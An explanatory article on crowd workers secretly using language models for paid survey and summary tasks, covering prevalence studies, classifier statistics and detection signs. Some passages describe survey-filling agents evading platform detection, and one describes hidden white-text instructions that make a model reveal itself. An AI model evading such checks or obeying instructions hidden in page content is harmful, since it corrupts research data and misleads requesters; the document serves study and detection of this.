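# Crowd workers' undisclosed use of language models, and workflows that combine models with human crowds

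## What is crowd work, and why would a worker use a language model?

Crowd work is paid piecework that people do online, in small units, for clients they rarely meet. A researcher or company, the requester, posts a task on a platform, anyone who qualifies can take it, and the requester pays a fee for each completed task. The people who take these tasks are crowd workers, and a worker's completed response to a task is a submission. A task might be to fill in a survey, tag a batch of photographs, transcribe a recording or summarize an article. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, workers have been able to paste many of these tasks into a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to instructions, and submit the output. Doing so without telling the requester is undisclosed model use, whether or not the requester has forbidden it.

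Much of the research on the subject has drawn its workers from two platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. MTurk opened in 2005 and at its peak reportedly connected more than 500,000 workers with tasks, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. It was named after an eighteenth-century machine that supposedly played chess by itself but had a human player hidden inside. MTurk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that Amazon shut the platform permanently on September 30, 2026. Prolific remains open and has a narrower purpose. *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) describes it as a platform for academic studies, mostly behavioral, user and market research.

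### From posting to payment

On MTurk the unit of work was the "Human Intelligence Task", a self-contained question with a stated reward. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, a worker chose a task from a list, accepted it, and had a limited time to finish before the platform offered it to someone else. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the submitted work, after which the platform approved it automatically. Workers were paid only for approved work. Amazon did not arbitrate disputes, so a worker who thought a rejection was unfair could only write to the requester, who might not reply.

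A study on Prolific works in much the same way, though the unit is usually a whole survey or experiment. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) shows the process from the requester's side. Xu and Malkin put a survey about drones and privacy on their university's server and recruited 250 people through the two platforms in July and August 2025. They paid $1.25 for a five-minute version and $2.50 for a ten-minute one, which comes to $15 an hour if the time estimates hold. Prolific limits the grounds on which a researcher may reject a response and takes reports of suspected model use through its support portal. Xu and Malkin think these rules, though they protect participants, probably lead researchers to report too little.

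Both platforms keep an approval rate for each worker, the share of past submissions that requesters accepted, and requesters use it to filter who can take part. Xu and Malkin admitted only people above 98%. *What do crowd workers think about creative work?* (2020) used the same threshold and also required MTurk workers to have completed at least 1,000 tasks. A newcomer with 100 approvals and three rejections has a rate of about 97% and cannot enter such studies, while a veteran with 1,000 approvals can have 20 rejections and still qualify. On MTurk, the rate also helped determine "Masters" status, which gave workers access to more tasks.

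The approval rate measures only how often earlier requesters accepted a worker's submissions. Requesters approve a model's answer if they can't recognize it, and answers they never check are approved by default. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including suspected model users who had passed their 98% filter. A worker could build the same record with fluent model text as with careful work.

The data have different uses. Krystal Kauffman, who began working on MTurk in 2015, lists surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and government work among its tasks in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Researchers also run experiments on crowd platforms. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) compared 594 essays by 297 people on Prolific, who were paid £20 an hour, some in a treatment group and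 the rest in a control group. Companies and researchers also buy labels, which are human answers attached to examples, such as whether a comment is hateful. A machine-learning system learns from these labels to classify new examples. *Crowdsourcing or AI Sourcing* counts the demand for labels among the main causes of crowd work's growth.

Crowd workers also evaluate AI systems. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), MTurk workers chatted with one of six language models for 10 to 15 minutes, and then an automated interviewer asked them about the experience. The instructions prohibited the use of an outside chatbot. A worker who used one anyway could have submitted its opinion of the model instead of their own.

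In each case the requester is paying for a person's own answer. Amazon made this explicit on MTurk. It limited how many tasks a worker could do in a day, partly to stop robots and scripts and to ensure that workers used "their independent, human judgement".

### The arithmetic of a fixed fee

Workers are paid by the task, not by the hour, so they earn more per hour when they work faster. Suppose a requester pays $2.00 for a summary of a short article. A worker who takes ten minutes to write each summary by hand can finish six in an hour and earn $12. If the worker instead pastes the article into a language model, then copies and trims the reply, each summary takes two minutes, and the worker can finish thirty in an hour and earn $60.

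Suppose, again with invented numbers, that requesters reject a share *p* of the summaries that come from a model and none of those written by hand. A worker who uses a model then earns 60 × (1 − *p*) dollars an hour, which stays above $12 until *p* reaches 0.8. Lost fees alone would therefore deter the worker only if requesters caught and rejected more than four summaries in five. The greater threat is that rejections lower the worker's approval rate. If requesters reject just three submissions in every hundred, the rate settles at 97%, and the worker no longer qualifies for studies that require 98%. But this deters workers only if requesters reject the model-written work they catch, and they may not. Xu and Malkin, for example, decided to pay everyone.

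The $60 figure also depends on an unlimited supply of summaries. If the platform has only six on offer, the worker earns $12 either way but saves 48 minutes, which are worth whatever the next task pays. Those minutes matter to people who do many tasks a day. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that when Simone Zhang of New York University and two co-authors surveyed around 800 people on Prolific, 40% had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours.

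Real fees were often far lower than $2. Tasks on MTurk typically paid a few cents, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026). A fixed fee also means that workers earn less per hour when a requester underestimates how long a task takes. *What do crowd workers think about creative work?* initially paid $1 on MTurk and £1 on Prolific, then added bonuses to bring everyone up to at least $7.50 an hour because its time estimates had been too low. If a requester does not make up the difference, a worker can use a model to finish faster and recover the hourly wage.

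This pressure varies from worker to worker. Kauffman turned to MTurk when an illness forced her to work from home, relied on it as a full-time job, and rejects the idea that workers like her freely chose low pay. For *‘Neither work nor leisure’*, Muldoon and Apostolidis (2023) surveyed 1,189 people in the United Kingdom who worked on Prolific, Clickworker and MTurk, and found relatively high satisfaction despite the low pay. The incentive also varies with the task, because a model saves a lot of typing on a summary or an open-ended question but very little on multiple-choice questions.

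Xu and Malkin add that someone who answers a political or product survey may see their opinion change something, while a participant in a scientific study gets the fee and no other direct benefit. *Crowdsourcing or AI Sourcing* points out that workers have used scripts and other tools as shortcuts for more than ten years, and that a language model can be seen as one more.

### Three kinds of model use

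*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements covered by the phrase "AI in surveys", which differ a good deal in how hard they are to set up.

- **Assisted responding.** A person holds the account, takes the survey and gets a model's help with some answers, typically the open-ended ones.
- **An agent on a single errand.** A person gives a survey's link to an agent, software that uses a language model to read pages, click and type, and the agent completes the whole survey.
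- **Agents embedded in a platform.** Agents complete surveys inside a platform's managed pool of participants, over time and with no human involvement.

In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave three commercial browser agents their drone survey and the instruction "Fill out the survey for me". Perplexity's agent completed the basic version in all ten runs, Claude's completed it in five, and Gemini's refused every time.

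An embedded agent must also build a believable account history, pass checks on its device, and avoid leaving patterns that a platform could spot across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues draw this distinction to criticize Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who in 2025 described an agent that answered survey questions and evaded detection. They argue that he demonstrated the single errand but drew conclusions about the embedded kind. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, makes the same objection in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, where he compares the two to robbing a piggy bank and robbing a vault.

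The distinction is sound, but the reassurance that comes with it deserves more caution. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific and Rothschild himself used to advise the company, as their manuscript discloses. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected the manuscript. Lin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against determined adversaries. Another case falls between the errand and the embedded agent: a real person with a real account and a long history who sends an agent to every study on offer. That person already has the required credible history, so the platform would have to notice the change in behavior.

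Lin classifies the same cases by how much of the answer still comes from a person, and names three pathways: full delegation, partial mediation and spillover. In full delegation, on the plain meaning of the term, the model answers in the person's place. This includes both kinds of agent and a worker who pastes in a question and returns the reply unread. In partial mediation, the person still takes part, but the model shapes what they submit. Spillover is the loosest term, but it would naturally cover a model's influence on people who are not consulting one at that moment. There is some evidence of such an influence. Xu and Malkin cite work by Yakura and colleagues, who observed that people have become more likely to use words that language models favor, such as "delve".

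For Lin, the damage begins when consulting a model affects how a worker arrives at an answer, not just how they word it. A person who knows what they think about drones and asks a model to fix the grammar has still given their own opinion, but a person who asks the model what the privacy concerns are and then agrees with its list has not.

### What workers say about their reasons

Workers tend to describe milder uses of models. According to Xu and Malkin, Schirra and colleagues interviewed 17 participants in online studies and found that they used models to polish responses rather than to create them. Seventeen interviews can show that this motive exists but not how common it is, which Schirra and colleagues did not try to estimate. Interviewees also have some reason to give the more respectable account of what they do.

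Zhang and her co-authors reduced the pressure to hide model use by promising their Prolific respondents that admitting to it would not affect their eligibility for future studies. The most common reason for using a model was again help with expressing thoughts, according to *AI in Surveys*, a blog post on the study. Many of those who did not use one gave moral reasons, because they felt that it would cheat the research or make their answers less valid.

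Even a worker who only wants help with wording may get part of their view from the model if that view is half-formed when they ask. Xu and Malkin hold that editing assistance would not affect a study's results, whereas an answer with no human input would, and that a researcher cannot tell from the finished text which happened.

Some people also invent their answers outright. Data & Society's *Chatbots in Disguise* describes interviews about lived experience in which the researchers realized they were hearing answers prepared by ChatGPT. Some interviewees kept a script of likely questions and answers beside the screen and read from it word for word to pass as believable participants.

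The platform seems to matter too. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, asked workers on MTurk, Clickworker and Prolific about their use of generative AI at two points in time. Reported use did not change between the two dates, but MTurk workers reported using such tools much more often than workers on the other two platforms. The comparison does not explain the gap, but pay, vetting and the mix of tasks could all contribute. Some workers may also be less willing to admit using these tools if their platform forbids it, and Prolific has told its workers "please don't use AI assistance tools".

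### Bad answers before language models

Requesters were receiving careless and fraudulent answers long before workers began using language models. In 2020 a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that some Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman and others tried to replicate it and found serious problems with the quality of the data. Between 2018 and 2023 he and his colleagues also studied who was behind poor-quality responses, in work summarized by the Association for Psychological Science. They showed MTurk workers with a history of poor data pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that the suspected bots were people, many with little English, and the team found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk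 worker accounts. Litman's company sells protection against bad respondents, so he has a financial interest in the subject, but the picture test and the interviews are direct evidence that humans were answering.

In 2022 Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans. Cuskley and Sulik replied in 2024 that Webb and Tangney had used raw data without the usual screening, counted people who never finished the questionnaire, and treated a failed attention check (a question that tests whether the respondent is reading) as the sign of a bot. Humans fail such checks at similar rates, especially when the survey is long, dull and badly paid. Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of responses are usually junk, depending on the platform. The same objection applies to researchers who now treat a failed check as proof that a worker used a language model.

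## How did the first studies estimate that a third of workers were using models?

The figure of a third comes from two studies led by researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in the summer of 2023. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers on one MTurk task had used a language model. A follow-up on Prolific about a month later put the share near 35%. Because the researchers couldn't see who had opened a chatbot in either study, they inferred it with a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and checked the result against a record of what workers had typed and pasted.

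### A task from before ChatGPT

A classifier needs examples of both human and model-written answers to learn the difference, and by 2023 a newly collected answer could have come from either source. The researchers therefore reran a task from *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), a study of how information degrades as people pass it on. In the original study, MTurk workers shortened the abstracts of 16 papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition, and other workers then shortened those summaries further. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so none of those summaries could have come from it. The task also depended on human writers, because it was meant to show what people lose or distort when they summarize.

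The 2023 version kept only one step, in which a worker read an abstract of about 400 words and wrote a summary of at least 100. The researchers paid $1 per summary and estimated that each would take four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. The instructions warned that someone would inspect some of the summaries by hand, but they did not mention language models, so a worker who used one broke no stated rule. Around June 1, 2023, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries, and the researchers removed duplicates, leaving 46. A script on the page recorded keystrokes and every copy or paste.

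### A detector for one task

The researchers first tried existing detectors. GPTZero, a commercial product, recognized only six of ten summaries that they had generated with ChatGPT. They therefore built their own detector by fine-tuning e5-base, a general-purpose text model, which meant training it further on examples of the two kinds of text they wanted it to tell apart.

The human examples were the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study. For the model examples, Veselovsky and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 summaries of each abstract, 320 in all. They used the task's instructions as the prompt because they saw in the logs that workers often copied them, presumably to paste into a chatbot.

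They then tested the classifier on summaries it had not been trained on. It classified 99% correctly when those summaries were chosen at random. In a harder test, they trained it on summaries of 12 of the abstracts and tested it on summaries of the other four. It still classified 97% correctly, so it had not just memorized how ChatGPT describes particular papers. The researchers attribute these scores to a lack of variety in ChatGPT's summaries.

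High scores on these tests do not guarantee the same accuracy on new submissions, because the human and ChatGPT examples differed in more than authorship. The workers in 2019 had to write to a fixed number of characters and could not paste text into the page, while ChatGPT followed the 2023 instructions, which asked for at least 100 words. A classifier can use any consistent difference between its training examples, including length, and the test examples contained the same differences. A summary that a person wrote in 2023, under the new instructions and with pasting allowed, might not closely resemble the human examples from 2019.

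### Twenty-one summaries or fifteen

The classifier gives each summary a probability of being model-written, so the researchers had to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, it flagged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46%. With a cutoff of 98%, it flagged 15, or 33%. The published range of 33% to 46% comes from these two results, which differ by six summaries.

The uncertainty from the small sample is much wider. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of a study, runs from 31% to 61% at the lower cutoff and from 20% to 45% at the higher one. These intervals account only for chance in which workers took the task, not for the classifier's mistakes.

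Almost every worker submitted a single summary, so the share of submissions and the share of workers are nearly the same. The figure covers only workers who used a model for this task, so the share who had ever used one for crowd work must be at least as high.

### What the paste records add

Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries. They had typed the other five entirely in the text box, and at the 98% cutoff the classifier labeled all five as human. Veselovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier rarely flags human writing by mistake. But five summaries are weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

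Many workers pasted phrases or whole passages from the abstract and rearranged them, so pasting alone doesn't show that someone used a model. The researchers therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries this stretch was less than 10% of the abstract's length, and the classifier flagged ten of those. If pasted text didn't come from the abstract, its most likely source in June 2023 was a chatbot, though some workers may have written a draft in a word processor and pasted that.

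The link between low overlap with the abstract and being flagged as model-written also results partly from how the classifier was trained. Its examples of human writing included the abstracts, so it would tend to label a summary that borrowed heavily from one as human, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Estimating a share with an imperfect classifier

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and both affect the count. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Its true-positive rate is the share of model-written texts that it correctly flags. If the true share of model-written texts is *p*, then

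flagged share = true-positive rate × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 40% of submissions, catches 95% of model-written text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. The true share is (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 39%. In a batch of 1,000 submissions, about 389 would be model-written. The classifier would catch 370 of them, miss 19, and wrongly flag about 30 of the 611 human ones. These errors largely cancel out, so the correction only lowers the estimate from 40% to about 39%.

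Correcting for the classifier's errors matters much more when few workers use models. If the same classifier flags 6% of submissions, the corrected share is only 1.1%, and about five of every six flagged submissions were written by the workers themselves. If it flags 4%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumed error rates are wrong for this sample or the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

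Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and epidemiologists have used it since. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large partly because the test's false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

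Edwards and colleagues also stress that the error rates must be the same for the texts or people being studied as for those used to measure them, which is difficult to achieve with writing. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used word choice to estimate the share of model-written text in computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which were older than ChatGPT. The estimate was 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers, so they corrected the two groups separately. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set a detector to wrongly flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but found that it wrongly flagged a higher share on real web pages.

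#### Averaging probabilities instead

Another method skips the cutoff and averages the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives 30 summaries a 90% probability of being model-written, 20 a probability of 40% and 50 a probability of 4%. Counting only those above 50% gives a share of 30%. Averaging gives an expected 27 + 8 + 2 = 37 model-written summaries out of 100, which is higher because summaries below the cutoff now count in part.

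The average is right only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 40% of the texts given a probability of 40% are model-written. Calibration depends on how common model-written text is in the sample. If 62% of the calibration examples are model-written, a text correctly scored at 50% among them would have only about a 23% chance of being model-written in a sample where the true share is one third.

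Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, argue that the choice of method depends on whether the label exists before the text. If it does, as with authorship, it is reasonable to assume that each author's style stays the same while the mix of authors changes, and the correction formula relies on this assumption. If the label is a reader's judgment of a finished text, such as whether a review is helpful, they recommend calibrated probabilities. Whether a model wrote a summary is a question of authorship, so in principle the correction fits better. In their experiments, though, the correction clearly beat an ordinary average of probabilities only when they had artificially made the shares in the two samples very different. On real data with authorship-like labels, no method was reliably best.

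Where possible, Card and Smith prefer to label a random sample of the texts by hand and count the labels. Researchers studying undisclosed model use can't do this, because only the worker knows how the summary was produced.

### The same task on Prolific

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran the task on Prolific on July 3, 2023, for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. This was a larger team, with at least one member from Prolific. They paid workers £9 an hour and again gave them no instructions about models. The preprint reports 168 workers. The version published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2025 reports 161, although its methods section still mentions 168 summaries and all the estimates are unchanged. The main estimate, 33.3%, is exactly 56 out of 168 and does not match any whole number out of 161, so the percentages probably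 come from the larger sample.

The team fine-tuned a newer version of e5-base on far more text. The data consisted of 724 human summaries from 2019, in three lengths, and 1,440 summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team held back part of each set for testing. The use of several lengths and two prompts made it harder for the classifier to rely on length alone. The team then estimated the share in three ways.

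| Method | Estimated share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count summaries with a probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9% to 40.1% |
| Average the calibrated probabilities | 35.2% | 29.8% to 40.6% |
| Correct the count for error rates | 35.4% | 27.8% to 43.0% |

The three results agree closely, but all are based on the same classifier's scores. If it misclassified what people wrote on Prolific in 2023, all three would be wrong.

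The corrected figure also relies on error rates that the team measured on the training set, where a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes than on new text. Card and Smith's version of the formula uses held-out text for this reason. The corrected interval looks too narrow as well. If the false-positive rate was close to zero, moving from 33.3% to 35.4% implies a true-positive rate of about 94%, and dividing the first interval's width by 0.94 gives almost exactly the width of the corrected one. The formula gives that width when the error rates are treated as exact rather than estimated.

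The calibration is hard to assess. The preprint's appendix reports that it reduced the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 0.897 to 0.782. Unless these figures are percentages, the gap seems too large for such an accurate classifier.

The team again compared the classifier's decisions with the copying records, which it had not used to train the classifier. Workers had copied and pasted in 53% of cases, whereas on MTurk they had pasted in 89%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries with copying and 9% of those without. Both groups were much larger than in the MTurk study, which had only five typed summaries, so this is considerably better evidence. Among the summaries with copying, no flagged one overlapped with its abstract by more than 40%, while five unflagged ones overlapped by more than half.

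The 9% may include workers who used a model without leaving a trace in the log, for example by retyping its answer from another screen. But if they all wrote unaided, the classifier's false-positive rate on new human text was 9%. Using that rate in the formula, with a true-positive rate of 94%, lowers the estimate from 35% to about 29%. GPTZero, which the team ran as an outside check, flagged 28.5% of the same summaries. In a second study on July 23, about prevention, the estimate for workers under no restrictions was 27.6%. A share somewhat below a third is therefore at least as plausible as one above it.

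The shares at the 50% cutoff were 46% for MTurk and 33% for Prolific, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that MTurk workers used models more. The difference in pasting is much larger, though pasting also includes text taken from the abstract.

### How far the estimate reaches

Together, the studies made a strong case that undisclosed model use was already common on at least one kind of paid writing task about seven months after ChatGPT's release. This would hold even if the estimated share were off by ten points or more in either direction. At 20%, a requester who bought 100 summaries to study how people summarize would still receive about 20 written with a model's help.

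Veselovsky and colleagues went further and concluded that machines already produced much of the text that requesters collect through crowdsourcing. Forty-six summaries of medical abstracts cannot support such a broad claim, and the researchers say elsewhere in the preprint that they do not know whether the result extends to other tasks. They chose summarization partly because it is laborious for people and easy for models, so workers had more reason to use a model than they would for a task such as a multiple-choice survey.

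Workers on these platforms also choose their tasks, and a fixed $1 per summary may have especially attracted model users. Both effects would make model use more common on this task than in crowd work overall.

Other errors could have made the estimate too low. The researchers trained both classifiers only on output from OpenAI's models, so the classifiers might have missed summaries written by other companies' chatbots. They might also have missed summaries that workers had rewritten heavily. If a worker asked a model to explain the abstract and then wrote the summary alone, the classifiers would probably have labeled it as human, even though the model had shaped what the worker understood.

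The method is also hard to apply to other crowd work. It needed answers to the same task from before ChatGPT, which few requesters have, and about a paragraph of text from each worker. It can't be used on labels such as "hateful" or "not hateful", which are the same words whether a person or a model chose them.

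## Which signs show that a model wrote an answer, and how reliable are they?

The classifiers from 2023 needed pre-ChatGPT answers to the same task, so most requesters have to look for other signs. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, and 44 of them had noticed model-written answers in their own crowd data. Of these 44, 28 had relied on an AI-like writing style, 28 on unusually fast completion, and only five on an automated detector.

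There is some evidence that style can help identify answers written by a model, but very little that speed can. Records of how a worker entered the text are more informative than either, though they can't show who wrote it.

### A survey with detailed logs

Xu and Malkin compared many of these signs on the same people. Their drone survey mixed multiple-choice and open-ended questions with two attention checks and a comprehension check. A script on the page recorded timing, keystrokes, mouse clicks, tab switches, and whatever participants copied or pasted. About 50 people took each of five versions. One version, on MTurk, blocked copying and pasting. This changed people's behavior so much that most of the detection results cover only the 199 people who took the other four versions.

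Xu and Malkin counted someone as a model user if a model had helped with at least one open-ended answer, but they had no independent record of who had used one. They had tried to get such a record in a pilot by randomly assigning 88 student volunteers to use a model or not, but the students behaved differently from paid workers. Some submitted several paragraphs of model text without trimming it, and the students did not browse other websites during the survey, whereas paid workers often did.

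The researchers therefore read every response and its log by hand, wrote rules to pick out the suspicious ones, and treated the people who met those rules as suspected model users. Their results show how well one sign agrees with another, but not how often either correctly identifies model use.

The rules flagged 46 of the 199 people. Of those 46, 41 were on MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific. Any habit more common among MTurk workers than Prolific workers would therefore look like a sign of model use, even if it wasn't one.

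### Copying, pasting and typing

Copying and pasting is the easiest way to move a question into a chatbot and the reply back into a survey. A single copy or paste is weak evidence of model use, because people also copy a term to look it up or move a sentence of their own. In Xu and Malkin's data, 30.7% of responses contained at least one copy or paste. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, observed up to 45% of participants copying or pasting, which they treat as an upper bound on model use.

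Xu and Malkin therefore flagged anyone who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from outside it. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, because a worker can give a chatbot a screenshot without copying any text. One participant pasted a passage that still contained "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting.

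These rules would wrongly flag a worker who drafts every answer in a word processor. They would miss a worker who uses screenshots and pastes only one or two answers, or who retypes what the model wrote. Xu and Malkin doubt that people retype answers, because it would save no time, but it would still save them the effort of thinking of an answer.

Keystroke counts are a more direct check. A 50-word answer has around 300 characters, so if the log contains only 15 keystrokes, the person did not type it. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, applied this check to 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. Their tool flagged people who pasted text or typed too few keystrokes for the length of their answers. The researchers then compared the flagged participants' keystrokes with their final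 text by hand and concluded that about 9% of all participants had submitted text from elsewhere.

That comparison is good evidence that a person did not type the answer, but not that a model wrote it. Asher and colleagues allow for "other forms of outsourced responding", and someone who dictates answers would also leave few keystrokes. But a worker who retypes a model's answer leaves a normal number of keystrokes.

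Typing rhythm might reveal retyped answers, since people pause and revise differently when they compose than when they transcribe. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) combined typing records with the text itself to recognize transcribed and paraphrased model output. On writers and texts new to the detector, it reached F1 scores of 64% to 96%. An F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of model-written texts that the detector catches. The wide range makes it hard to predict how well it would work on a new survey. Xu and Malkin found nothing suspicious in the keystroke timings from their own data.

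### Tabs, clicks and time

Suspected model users switched tabs significantly more often than other participants, as one would expect if they were visiting a chatbot. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched at least as many times as the survey had open-ended questions. This agreed with their main rules for 79.9% of people, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 77%. Its F1 score was only 0.545, which together with the agreement rate implies that it flagged 24 of the 46 suspected users and 18 of the 153 others. Mouse clicks did not help distinguish the groups, averaging about 72 for suspected users and 69 for everyone else.

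Suspected model users had a median completion time of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that model users are slower, but it also doesn't support the expectation that they are faster. Part of the gap could also come from differences between the platforms, for example if MTurk workers more often had several tasks open at once.

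Another reason total time is a poor guide is that workers often use a chatbot for only a small part of a study. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their submission records to identify conversations that took place during a study. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the study's duration. A worker who consults a chatbot about one question out of twenty will finish in about the usual time. Assistance was more common in longer studies.

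Velutharambath and colleagues point out that very fast completion is a reason to suspect careless answers, whether or not the worker used a model. But a requester who screened only for speed would have missed most of the workers Xu and Malkin suspected of using one.

### What the text gives away

Lebrun and colleagues (2024) warned in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* that many survey answers are shorter than the minimum length text classifiers need to detect model writing. They also found that automatic detection was ineffective when a service had rewritten the model's text to disguise it.

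Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors on answers whose origin they knew. The human answers came from three surveys conducted before 2020. The researchers generated the model answers in three ways: a model wrote an answer from the question alone, a model polished a person's existing answer, or an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random model answer as more suspicious than a random human one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

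The best detector on each survey scored between about 0.8 and 0.93 on answers that a model wrote from scratch. The best scores were only 0.64 to 0.74 on answers that a model had polished, and around 0.6 on answers from agents. The weak result on polishing matters because many workers say they use models to polish their answers.

A detector built for surveys may do better. NORC, a survey research organization, trained one on answers from its own panel and from four language models, and claims that more than 99% of the answers it flags were written by a model. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) compared two cheaper methods in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*. One asks a language model to judge each answer. The other generates many model answers to the same question in advance and looks for submissions that resemble them. Xu and Malkin note that the second method depends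 on guessing how workers word their prompts.

Experienced readers can be accurate on long texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people judge whether a model had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five annotators who often wrote with language models was wrong about only one. But an article contains far more evidence than a two-sentence answer, and few requesters can have five such readers check every answer. The computer science students in Lebrun and colleagues' experiment were right about 76% of the time.

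In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers independently rated how likely each response was to be model-written. Their agreement was 0.718, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They rated 11 people as genuine whom the paste and self-report rules had flagged, and suspected six whom the rules had not. Suspected users' answers also received higher ratings for polish and detail. These qualities probably influenced the raters' judgments, and a reader who relies on polish will tend to suspect people who write well.

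Formatting can give more specific clues. Fourteen of the 44 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues had noticed leftover markup, such as the asterisks chatbots use for bold text. A University of Michigan trial, *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses* (2026), tested whether the encoding of quotation marks can identify text pasted from a chatbot.

All of these methods work only on free text, but Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. A worker who asks a chatbot which option to pick also leaves nothing in the paste log, except perhaps a copied question.

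### Questions that people and models answer differently

Xu and Malkin included two short open-ended questions as attention checks. One was "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Of the 46 people suspected of using a language model, 16 named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other 153 did. People in that group more often chose someone they knew, such as a relative who had died, or a performer such as Taylor Swift.

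The second question was "What's the shape of a red ball?" About 80% of suspected users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said "round" or "a circle". Suspected users were also more likely to write more than one word (41% against 6%), as in "A red ball typically has a spherical shape."

Naming a scientist rarely led to a disputed flag but missed 30 of the 46 suspected users. "Sphere" identified far more of them, but a person could reasonably give that answer too. Both patterns may partly reflect differences between MTurk and Prolific workers, and both may change as models change. When Xu and Malkin informally put the dinner question to three chatbots, ChatGPT often suggested Leonardo, Gemini suggested Ada Lovelace and Grok suggested Elon Musk. A requester would have to collect fresh model answers for each study.

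ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the comprehension check correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them, but only 67% of suspected model users did, compared with 91% of other workers. The researchers suspect that these workers used a model for the open-ended questions and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without reading. If so, ordinary checks can still catch some model users, but by detecting carelessness rather than model use.

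Researchers can also hide an instruction in the page, for example in white text on a white background, that tells a model to include telltale wording in its answer. A worker who copies the whole question into a chatbot also copies the hidden instruction. Xu and Malkin had heard of this method working but did not test it on participants. One drawback is that screen-reading software may read the hidden text aloud to blind participants.

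### Asking the worker

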